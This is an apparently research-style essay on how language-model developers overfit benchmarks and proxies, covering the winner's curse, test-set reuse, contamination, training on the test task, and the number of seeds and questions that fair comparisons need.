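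Suppose a firm is choosing a depot, and the daily cost is the number of deliveries times the hours each one takes. On half the days there are 10 deliveries and the roads are clear, so a delivery from depot A takes 1 hour. On the other half there are 30 deliveries and the roads are busy, so it takes 3 hours. A delivery from depot B always takes 2.25 hours. The firm multiplies the average number of deliveries, 20, by the average time for each depot. This predicts a daily cost of 40 for A and 45 for B, so the firm chooses A. But A's average daily cost is (10 × 1 + 30 × 3)/2 = 50. The firm chose the wrong depot even though its averages were right, because deliveries from A take longer on the days when there are more of them.

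A direct method could learn to predict 2.5 hours for depot A, which is not the true average but gives the right cost. Cameron and colleagues proved that when the cost multiplies correlated quantities in this way, the ratio between the two methods' costs can be arbitrarily large. When the quantities combine linearly, predicting the averages is optimal.

This result is consistent with the theorems that favour likelihood. The method failed because it reduced the distribution to separate averages, which omit the correlation between deliveries and travel times. A correct joint model would include that correlation, and fitting the model by likelihood would estimate it.

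Benchmark scores can depend on correlations too. Suppose that two models each get 90 per cent of the steps right on ten-step problems, and a problem counts only if every step is right. The first model's mistakes fall independently across all the steps, so it solves about 35 per cent of the problems, while the second model's mistakes all fall in the same tenth of the problems, so it solves 90 per cent. Average accuracy per step is the same for both, although the second model is far better on the target. A developer could fix this without optimising the benchmark directly, by using a proxy that keeps the results for each problem together.

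### Difficulties in fitting directly

The theorems mostly assume that the firm can find the best parameters for either method, which can be hard for direct fitting. Qi, Grigas and Shen (2021), in *Integrated Conditional Estimation-Optimization*, point out that when a problem has constraints, the best decision often stays the same as the parameters change and then jumps. Gradient methods get stuck on the flat stretches, much as they do with benchmark accuracy. They replace the jumps with a smooth approximation, so even the direct method optimises a stand-in for the real cost.

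A smoother decision rule can also make decisions more robust. In *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the decision problem so that a small error in the predicted costs can no longer move the decision to a distant extreme. They train the predictor through this penalised problem. On transport and investment problems, the method performed as well as its rivals or better, although its cost predictions were often less accurate. The gains were clearest when data were scarce, decisions had many dimensions or the model was badly wrong. The method also outperformed a version that trained without the penalty and added it only when making decisions, so part of the gain came from training for the rule that the firm would use.

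These results don't mean that direct fitting is always better when data are scarce. *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026) tests a method designed to make the best decisions from a limited sample. When the model was slightly wrong, this method had the lowest regret in most settings, but estimate-then-optimise came close. In tests with a correct model, more accurate predictions generally went with lower regret, although the most accurate method did not always have the lowest regret.

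### Applying the results to benchmarks

The tradeoff between bias and variance also applies to benchmarks. It fits the results from DataDecide, where likelihood proxies ranked corpora better at small scale and accuracy tended to do better closer to the target's scale. More questions and repeated training runs reduce the noise in accuracy, but they don't reduce a mismatch between the proxy and the target. A developer therefore has more reason to use the benchmark instead of a proxy as the budget for measurement grows.

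The firm measures the true cost of each possible stock level on its past data, so its direct method has little bias once it has enough observations. However, a small model's accuracy is itself only a proxy for a large model's, so selecting a corpus by it might still give the wrong one, even with unlimited questions.

The proofs in favour of likelihood carry over less well to language models. The firm computes the likelihood of demand, which determines its costs, whereas a developer's loss on web pages measures the likelihood of text other than the benchmark. The Cramér–Rao bound gives no reason to think that this loss is the most efficient guide to a benchmark score. The 2023 theorem also requires a single best setting of the parameters, and its assumptions imply that the model has no more parameters than there are quantities to decide. A language model has billions of parameters, and many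 different settings produce the same behaviour.

The results in favour of direct fitting also depend on conditions that benchmarks often fail to meet. The theorems assume that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution the firm will face later, and that the cost is the firm's true objective. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and developers usually care about a wider ability that those questions only sample. In that case, the theorem about wrong models favours direct fitting for raising the score but implies nothing about the ability.

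In the stocking problem, demand also stays the same no matter how the firm chooses its stock. But training a language model on a score changes the model's outputs, and the score may be much less reliable for the new outputs, as happened with some translation metrics.

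## What repeated selection does to a benchmark

A developer who keeps choosing models or data by a benchmark score can overfit the benchmark in three ways. First, the model may do better on the benchmark's questions than it would on new ones of the same kind, because the selection was lucky or the model saw the questions in training. Second, the model can overfit the format and type of task. With enough practice at choosing between four lettered options, for example, its score overstates what it knows. Third, the improvement may be real but limited to a narrow range of abilities. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, for example, data selection aimed at ten benchmarks did worse than a standard filter on 39 others. Each problem needs its own test, since new questions in the old format, for example, can reveal only the first.

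### Picking the best of many

Suppose a developer tests 50 candidate models on the same 1,000 questions, and every candidate would get 60 per cent of all possible questions of this kind right. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155, or 1.55 points.

The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best one therefore looks 2.25 × 1.55 = 3.5 points better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) is about correcting for it in benchmark scores.

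The errors are in fact correlated, because all the candidates answer the same questions. If the sample contains many easy ones, all the scores rise together and no candidate gains on the others. With a correlation of 0.75 between errors, only a quarter of the variance affects the differences between candidates. This halves the relevant standard error, and therefore halves the inflation to about 1.7 points. At this accuracy, a correlation of 0.75 means that two candidates are both right or both wrong on 88 per cent of the questions.

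Selecting by the benchmark can still be worthwhile. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's true accuracy exceeds the average candidate's by about 1.2 points when the errors are independent and 1.8 points when they correlate at 0.75. But these gains are only 29 and 62 per cent of its measured lead, respectively. Small benchmarks exaggerate the winner's accuracy more. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the best of 50 equally good candidates with independent errors would score 8.6 points above its true accuracy.

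If every competitor searches equally hard, their scores are inflated by about the same amount and the ranking may stay the same. A competitor who searches harder gains an unfair advantage. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites a case in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of the ADMET leaderboards, which compare predictions of how drugs behave in the body.

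A developer can inflate a score much further by using earlier scores to construct the next candidate. Suppose someone fills in 100 answer sheets at random for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best sheet will score about 54 per cent. If they flip every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then take a majority vote of all 100 sheets on each question, they will score about 60 per cent without reading the questions. When a developer tests k models chosen in advance on n questions, the largest error grows roughly like √(log k / n), but with a strategy like this one it can grow like √(k / n).

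### New images for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. Many had tuned their models on the test images, so the theory gave good reason to distrust the results. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, gathering 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was lower on the new images than on the original test images, by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10.

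If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have suffered most, because their designers had more earlier results to learn from. The opposite happened. On ImageNet, the scores in per cent closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so a model that was 10 points better on the old images was about 11 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The ranking of the models barely changed on either benchmark.

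The new images were probably just harder for the models. For each candidate image, Recht and colleagues recorded what share of paid workers said it showed the labelled object. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, each using this share differently to select images. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below that on the original test set to 2.1 points above it, although every image came from the same pool and had a correct label. They acknowledge that they could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount.

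A random split of a single test set avoids this difference in difficulty. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, splits its test sets this way. Competitors see their scores on the public part while they work, and Kaggle uses the private part only for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points and about as likely to favour one part as the other. Even among the top tenth of submissions, any overfitting typically changed the score by less than 1 point. Five competitions had larger gaps, which the researchers attributed to very small test sets or, for the largest gap, to a split that wasn't random.

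*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) puts more stress on the danger of overfitting the public leaderboard. But it highlights the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores, so its examples are weak evidence of how common large gaps are.

The Kaggle result is less reassuring for language models than it looks, because some of the test sets were very large. The competition with the most submissions, about 35,000, had a public test set of 249,344 examples. With that many examples, the standard error is at most 0.1 points, so the best of 35,000 equally good submissions would score only about 0.4 points above its true accuracy by chance. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting from reuse, and many language-model benchmarks have far fewer.

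### Why reuse did less damage than feared

Large test sets and similarity between models each explain part of the good news. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two of them got the same result on 85 per cent of the images, compared with 62 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. At the models' average accuracy, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' mistakes, which would reduce the score inflation from picking the best model by more than a third. Standard theory allows researchers to test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 95 per cent chance that every measured accuracy is within 1 percentage point of the truth. Mania and colleagues calculate that, because the models are similar, researchers can test about four times as many. Both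 figures assume that researchers choose the models without looking at earlier scores.

Another explanation is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed that leaderboards do the same, reporting a new score only when a submission beats the record by a clear margin. Even without the margin, only about five of 100 random answer sheets submitted one after another would set a record, so the submitter would learn too little for the majority vote to work.

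*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) offers an explanation based on compression and applies it to AI agents that do machine-learning research. If ten bits are enough to describe the winning model, it must be one of 1,024 possible models. As long as nobody used the test questions to draw up that list, selection inflates the winner's score by no more than picking the best of all 1,024 would. On the benchmark with 1,000 questions, that is about 5 points, however the agent searched.

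Modern benchmarks may weaken some of this protection by reporting separate scores for many subjects or skills. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, between two limits, the number of test questions needed for safe reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The proof covers leaderboards that must track the best result so far under every weighting of those criteria. The researchers also ran simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks and argue that responding only to clear improvements may protect such benchmarks less than people had assumed.

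### When the questions leak

Language models can also overfit a benchmark through their training data, because the web text they train on may contain the questions. This can happen even if the developer never uses the score to select anything.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for this with GSM1k, 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from a language model, and the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original. When annators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15-minute sessions, other annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. The new problems were therefore unlikely to be harder, a possibility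 that had been the main difficulty in interpreting the ImageNet results.

The worst models did 8 per cent worse on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave the original test questions a higher probability tended to drop more (Spearman correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised the questions. But memorisation did not account for most of their ability. Phi-2 dropped 6 per cent but still solved more than half of the new problems. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems, and the researchers suspected their developers of optimising for GSM8K.

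More recent evidence suggests that leaks have become worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only pretraining, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

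Leaks are especially a problem for a developer who chooses training data by benchmark accuracy, because they make a corpus more likely to be chosen. Suppose one corpus contains 5 per cent of a benchmark's questions with their answers, and a model trained on it gets all of those right instead of 60 per cent. Its score rises by 2 points, which is more than benchmark-targeted selection gained over the standard filter on the ten targeted benchmarks.

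Removing exact copies of benchmark questions from the training data may not be enough, because the data can still contain the same questions in different words, which researchers call *soft contamination*. Such text can also improve a model's answers to other questions of the same type that have no duplicate in training. Testing the model on new questions in the same style would then not reveal the full effect of the contamination.

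### Training on the test task

Developers can prepare a model for a type of test without showing it any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as legitimate but warn that it distorts comparisons. Their examples include adding question-and-answer text to pretraining and choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores, which is direct optimisation through selection.

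The researchers compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices. At equal training compute, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same relevant data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point.

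To find out what the newer models had learned, the researchers tested models on the questions in two formats. The first listed all four options with letters. The second presented each option separately, and the researchers took the answer text to which the model assigned the highest probability. The table gives the estimated difference between newer and older models, in points of accuracy.

| Benchmark | Options not shown together | Lettered options | Lettered options, after equal preparation |
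|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more. Memorised questions can't easily explain this, since the questions were the same in both formats. The researchers also fine-tuned only some of the older models, which gave them a lead of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Preparing all the models equally removed that lead.

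The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because there was no comparable change of format. Training on 600,000 worked problems can teach a model some mathematics as well as the style of the test, so the older models may have caught up by learning mathematics that the newer ones had already learned. A developer who wants a model that can do school mathematics would count that learning as a real improvement, even if others could reproduce it with a little extra training.

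Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, preparing the models equally by fine-tuning each one on a benchmark's training questions before testing it. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings from two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from 76 to 88 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

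Part of this agreement probably comes from scale. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the main factor behind their scores after preparation rose with training compute. The results are therefore less informative about choosing between recipes at equal scale.

Suitable preparation data can also be hard to find. In one test, a small mathematics model's accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset used to prepare it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, avoid the need for such data by preparing each model on the benchmark's own questions, with only one solved example. They first train the model on that example by reinforcement learning. The model then attempts the other questions repeatedly, and they reward the answers that agree with the majority.

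Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after preparation. Models trained on the outputs of a much stronger model kept an advantage, so not all the gains came from familiarity with the task. Wang and Heckel also prepared models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly equal on both halves, which makes overfitting during preparation unlikely. But both halves had long been public, so the preparation could still have brought out answers that the base model had memorised in pretraining.

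### What each defence detects

A developer can set aside part of a test and use it only once, after all choices are final. This gives an unbiased estimate of performance on new questions of the same kind. If the developer makes changes in response to the result and tests on the same part again, it becomes part of the selection. Splitting a benchmark that is already public does not protect against leaks, because both parts may be in the training text.

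Developers can overfit to a benchmark even when its questions are secret, if they see many scores. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024. If 10,000 entries each had a true accuracy of 40 per cent and made independent errors, the best score would be about 19 points too high by chance. The real entries were neither equally good nor independent, but a lead of a few points on such a test is still little evidence that an entry is better. Limiting the feedback, as Blum and Hardt proposed, slows this kind of overfitting but does not measure it.

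Fresh questions can reveal both lucky selection and leaks, provided they match the old ones in difficulty and type. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) compares scores on public benchmarks such as MMLU with scores on private tests built from recent research preprints. Completing passages from a preprint is a different task from answering an exam question, so a gap between the two scores could come from any of the three kinds of overfitting.

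| Defence | Particular questions | Format and type of task | Narrow range of abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set opened once | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Limited feedback | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
| Fresh questions of the same type | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Same questions in a new format | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Equal preparation | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Held-out benchmarks | Detects, but not separately | Detects if the format differs | Detects if the abilities differ |

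A developer can detect that a model has improved too narrowly only by using held-out benchmarks that test something different from the benchmark being optimised. A developer who optimises for one set of multiple-choice science questions and holds out another would learn little about whether the improvement extends to other formats or abilities.

### Whether a proxy avoids the problem

Suppose a developer ranks 10,000 candidates by their loss on web text and uses the benchmark only to test the winner. The benchmark played no part in the selection, so luck on its questions does not inflate the winner's score. Choosing by accuracy on 1,000 benchmark questions instead could inflate that score by as much as 6 points, if the candidates were equally good and their errors independent.

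But developers usually choose the proxy by how well it tracks the benchmark. Patel and colleagues picked theirs from 80, and RegMix chose a web loss after comparing it with losses on other domains. So luck on the benchmark can still affect the outcome, though less than in a direct search. If a developer fixes 80 text losses in advance, choosing the best candidate on each loss gives at most 80 different winners from the 10,000 candidates. Even if the developer tested all 80 winners and kept the best, the inflation would be at most 3.8 points.

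A proxy computed on the benchmark's own questions gives less protection, because a corpus that happens to suit those questions will do well on both accuracy and bits-per-byte. Bits-per-byte is also very sensitive to leaks. If a model has memorised 5 per cent of the answers and its bits-per-byte on them falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its average improves by 0.035. That is about four times the gap of 0.009 between the two ways of fitting the regression in Olmix.

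Loss on general text seems to depend less on familiarity with test formats, at least for base models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt ranked models by their loss on encyclopedia articles, forum posts and research papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. They measured this loss before preparing the models, yet for base models the ranking had an average Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after equal preparation. Scale probably explains much of this agreement too. For models fine-tuned to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51. Such fine-tuning tends to improve benchmark scores but worsen loss on general text.

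A proxy doesn't protect against narrow improvement if the developer chose it to track a narrow set of benchmarks. For example, a developer who kept only the proxies that tracked the ten test tasks in Belenki and colleagues' mixture experiments would discard the loss on GitHub code. They might then select mixtures that produce models worse at programming, even if they never ranked a model by its accuracy.

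## What a fair comparison must hold equal

To find out whether optimising a benchmark works better than optimising a proxy, a researcher has to change only the objective. The table compares how close ten cases came to this.

| Case | Objective | Compared with | Equal compute and tuning effort? | Proxies equally predictive? | Held-out benchmarks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, Krajewski and colleagues | Curve fitted to accuracy | Curve fitted through a loss | Same training runs, but perhaps not the same exclusions | Yes, but only across scales | No, larger models instead |
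| Ranking corpora, Magnusson and colleagues | Small models' accuracy | Four likelihood proxies | Yes | No | No |
| Ranking corpora, Patel and colleagues | Best of 80 proxies | Small models' accuracy | Compute yes, but 80 attempts against one | No | No |
| Mixtures, Belenki and colleagues | Loss on four tasks | General loss, and the sum of both | Nearly, but one search used a different regression | No | Yes, ten tasks |
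| Mixtures, Chen and colleagues (Olmix) | Bits-per-byte on 52 tasks | Other versions of the same search | Yes, one choice varied at a time | Not tested | No |
| Documents, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | Similarity to ten benchmarks | Similarity to 39 others, and a standard filter | Same pool and share of tokens, different tuning effort | Not tested | Yes, 39 |
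| Translation, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* | BLEU | Likelihood | No, BLEU training came on top of likelihood training | Not tested | Human ratings |
| Translation, Cer and colleagues | BLEU | TERp, METEOR and others | Same kind of search | No, some rivals agreed better with people | Human judgements |
| Reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues | One reward model | Average of five | Same optimisation, but five times as many reward models | Yes | Separate judges |
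| Stocking decisions, Elmachtoub and colleagues | Cost of the decision | Likelihood | Same data | Does not apply | New demand of the same kind |

Eisenstein and colleagues came closest to the Apple study's premise, because their reward models were almost equally accurate. But they compared one proxy with an average of proxies and did not optimise human preference directly. Krajewski and colleagues compared the target with a proxy, but only for forecasting.

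The cases consistently show that accuracy is a poor guide when small models score near chance, and that a loss on benchmark-like questions is better for choosing data than a loss averaged over unrelated text. In several of them, the gain shrank or disappeared when researchers measured something other than the objective they had optimised.

Some results disagree because the experiments were designed differently. Direct forecasts beat two-stage forecasts in the Apple study but lost to them in DataDecide, probably because the direct curves had different shapes. The operations research results that favour direct fitting assume that the firm measures its real costs, whereas a developer usually measures a small model's accuracy instead of the large model's.

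### The same data and a strong baseline

If one method selects from a better pool or trains on more text, its advantage may have nothing to do with its objective. The BETR researchers therefore kept the same share of tokens from each pool, because keeping the same share of documents would have given more text to a method that favoured long ones. They also avoided comparing corpora by training loss, because easy text gives a low loss whether or not a model learns much from it.

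Bits-per-byte can mislead in a similar way when models differ in how they learn or read text. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compared token-based models with models that read text byte by byte. The one-billion-parameter byte models had better bits-per-byte but worse benchmark scores. A comparison that uses this proxy should therefore keep the tokenisation and training objective fixed.

Any objective can look better than it is when compared with a weak baseline. In the BETR experiments, unfiltered text gave an average of 56.0 per cent on ten benchmarks, and selecting documents similar to 39 other benchmarks raised it to 60.9. Selecting documents similar to DM Mathematics, a collection of mathematics exercises, gave 60.4, so most of the improvement did not depend on using benchmarks as targets. The choice of target still mattered, because selecting documents similar to computer code from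 GitHub lowered the average to 52.3.

*Domain2Vec* (2025) includes another useful baseline. Like RegMix, it looks for the mixture with the lowest loss on Pile-CC, and it also trains a model on Pile-CC alone. If that model does as well as the optimised mixture, the search has added nothing.

### Counting the cost of the search

Researchers often count the compute for training models but leave out other costs. Patel and colleagues measure the cost of ranking corpora by the compute used to train the small models. This omits the compute that Llama 3.3 70B used to write the solutions. Training a 4-million-parameter model on 100 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁶ operations, so 25 of them take about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. If there were 10,000 questions and each solution had 200 tokens, writing the solutions would take

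2 × 70 billion × 2 million = 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations,

which is slightly more than all the training. Ranking by proxy would still be thousands of times cheaper than ranking by accuracy. However, the omission would matter in a comparison with a proxy that needs no solutions.

Methods also need equal numbers of trials, because more trials give a better chance of finding good settings. Only 7.9 per cent of the random settings that Lourie and colleagues tried suited a 4-million-parameter model. At that rate, four random trials have a 28 per cent chance of including a good setting, and 16 have a 73 per cent chance. With a 134-million-parameter model, four trials are enough for a 73 per cent chance. When Lourie and colleagues tried to fit a scaling law to small models, they found no law with four settings per size and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

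Unequal effort distorts a comparison less if the losing method received more of it. Lourie and colleagues tried about 512 settings for one arrangement of normalisation layers at each of two small sizes, and 128 for the other arrangement. The arrangement with fewer trials still scaled better over the sizes they tested, so the imbalance cannot explain its lead.

The number of trial runs may also explain why studies of data mixtures disagree. Chen and colleagues found that the best kind of regression depended on the number of runs. RegMix used about 30 runs per domain and a regression built from decision trees. Data Mixing Laws (Ye and colleagues, 2025) used about three runs per domain and a formula much like the one in Olmix. Each study may have favoured the regression that suited its number of runs.

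### Checking that the proxies are equally good

The Apple study's suggestion applies to proxies that predict the target about equally well, so a test of it has to begin with such proxies, and matching their correlations with the target is not enough. Viola gives an example with three options and three tasks, in which two evaluators both have a correlation of 0.954 with the real outcomes. If a developer picks an option for each task using the first evaluator, the picks score an average of 6.7 points below the best choices. With the second, they score 20 points below. Both correlations are raised by predicting which tasks are easy, which doesn't help the developer choose between options.

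The problem grows with the number of options. Viola proves that with 25 options and a correlation below about 0.94, the developer could in the worst case lose the whole range of possible scores. Proxies should therefore be compared among recipes of equal scale, by decision accuracy and by how many points their top choices score below the best recipe.

### Whether a benchmark can separate two models

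Heineman and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a benchmark is precise enough for such comparisons. They take models of the same size trained on different corpora and calculate

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints / average score over those checkpoints.

The signal-to-noise ratio is roughly the gap between the best and worst models divided by the random variation within a run.

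On ARC-Challenge, the signal-to-noise ratio for one-billion-parameter models was 6.6 for accuracy and 44.8 for bits-per-byte. If the true scores of 25 corpora were evenly spaced, a ratio of 6.6 would put neighbouring corpora 0.28 standard deviations of the noise apart, and comparing one checkpoint from each would order them correctly 58 per cent of the time. With a ratio of 44.8, they would be 1.9 standard deviations apart, and the order would be correct 91 per cent of the time.

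The next table compares bits-per-byte with each benchmark's usual score, which is accuracy or the share of programs that pass their tests. Decision accuracy measures how well the scores of 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking of one-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
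|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while signal or noise alone correlated with it only weakly. Using bits-per-byte also reduced the error from 2.3 to 0.4 per cent when forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's average.

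These numbers favour bits-per-byte, but they don't show how well it predicts large models' accuracy, which is what a developer whose target is accuracy needs to know. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy by applying the same measure to the small and the large models, so the last column shows how well small models' bits-per-byte predicts large models' bits-per-byte. A measure can predict its own value at larger scale and still favour a corpus that gives lower accuracy. The signal-to-noise ratio has the same limitation, since it is high for any measure that separates models consistently.

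Developers can also reduce noise without changing the measure by averaging it over several checkpoints, which takes extra evaluation but no extra training. When Heineman and colleagues averaged bits-per-byte over the last few checkpoints of both the small models (here with 60 million parameters) and the large ones, decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent.

### How many runs a one-point difference needs

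Two runs of the same recipe will differ if their random seeds differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats this spread as the control condition for any comparison of recipes, because it shows how much results vary when the recipe stays the same. In its fine-tuning experiments, the variation between training runs was about twice the error from having only 1,000 test questions, so error bars based on the number of questions alone would have been much too narrow.

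Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models to study this spread, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R-squared of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoints can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that researchers need the spread between separate runs to calculate how many seeds an experiment needs.

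If σ is that spread and Δ is the true difference between two methods, the usual formula for the number of runs per method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why*, which concerns reinforcement learning, found a spread of about 5 points. At that level, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method and a 2-point gain takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. For a difference of one point, the formula gives:

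| Spread between runs | Where researchers found it | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 points | BETR's ten-benchmark average | 1 |
| 1 point | Invented example | 16 |
| 2 points | The noisiest recipes in DataDecide, on most single tasks | 63 |
| 5 points | Reinforcement learning in *What Broke & Why* | about 390 |

Averaging over several benchmarks therefore saves a lot of compute. But one run is enough in the first row only because the BETR researchers had already measured the spread with ten other runs, using a tenth of the training text in their largest comparison.

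Estimates of the spread between seeds are also uncertain. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, calculates that two single runs must differ by 2.77σ before the gap exceeds ordinary seed variation, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. It estimates σ from six runs and warns that its seed counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for σ extends from about 0.6 to 2.5 times a six-run estimate. The required number of runs is proportional to σ squared, so it differs by a factor of about 15 between the two ends of that interval.

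It helps to pool estimates of run-to-run variation. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeated runs for five tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, and combined the five estimates of variation. For its main averages, it counts a difference as larger than run-to-run variation only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs.

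Few pretraining studies have the compute to repeat every run. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) used three seeds for each of four model designs, and only at one small scale. Three seeds were enough to confirm a difference of 0.015 in loss because loss varied so little between seeds, but they would rarely be enough to confirm a one-point difference in accuracy on a single benchmark.

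The researcher also has to repeat the whole search for the best mixture, not only the final training run, because the search result varies by chance too. Suppose that the search and the final training each add a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The combined standard deviation is then 0.71 points, and detecting a one-point difference takes eight complete searches per objective. If the researcher instead ran one search per objective and trained eight models on its result, the standard error of the difference would be 0.75 points, compared with 0.35 for eight complete searches.

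### Questions and scales

A fair comparison should report results on questions that were not used for optimising. Olmix minimises average bits-per-byte on 52 tasks and reports the same average. This is fine for comparing versions of the search, but it cannot show whether the chosen mixture suits other tasks. BETR selects documents using training questions, then reports results on test questions and 39 other benchmarks.

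Extra seeds cannot make up for too few questions. Suppose two models each get about 60 per cent right and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The standard error of the difference between them is 1.1 points with 1,000 questions and 0.35 points with 10,000, so a one-point lead on the smaller set could easily come from the choice of questions.

The method that wins at one scale can also lose at a larger one. Testing at several sizes guards against this, but extrapolating beyond those sizes may still pick the wrong winner. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to two arrangements of normalisation layers. The curves predicted that the losing arrangement would eventually overtake the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but never if both shared the same one. A comparison should therefore include a final test at a larger size that was not used to fit the curves.

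### An experiment that would answer the question

Data mixtures would be a good setting for the experiment, because a search over them can use any objective while the models still train in the ordinary way. The researcher would first train 25 one-billion-parameter models, each on a different mixture of the same domains, using the same number of tokens and the same tuning procedure. Their benchmark scores would give the true ranking of the mixtures. Small models trained on the same 25 mixtures would then provide candidate proxies, such as loss on web text, bits-per-byte on the benchmark's answers and loss on worked solutions.

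The comparison should include only proxies that rank the 25 mixtures about equally well, though 25 may be too few to establish this. The decision accuracy of a proxy with no predictive power has a standard deviation of 0.07 with 25 mixtures and 0.03 with 100, so two proxies can easily look more alike than they are.

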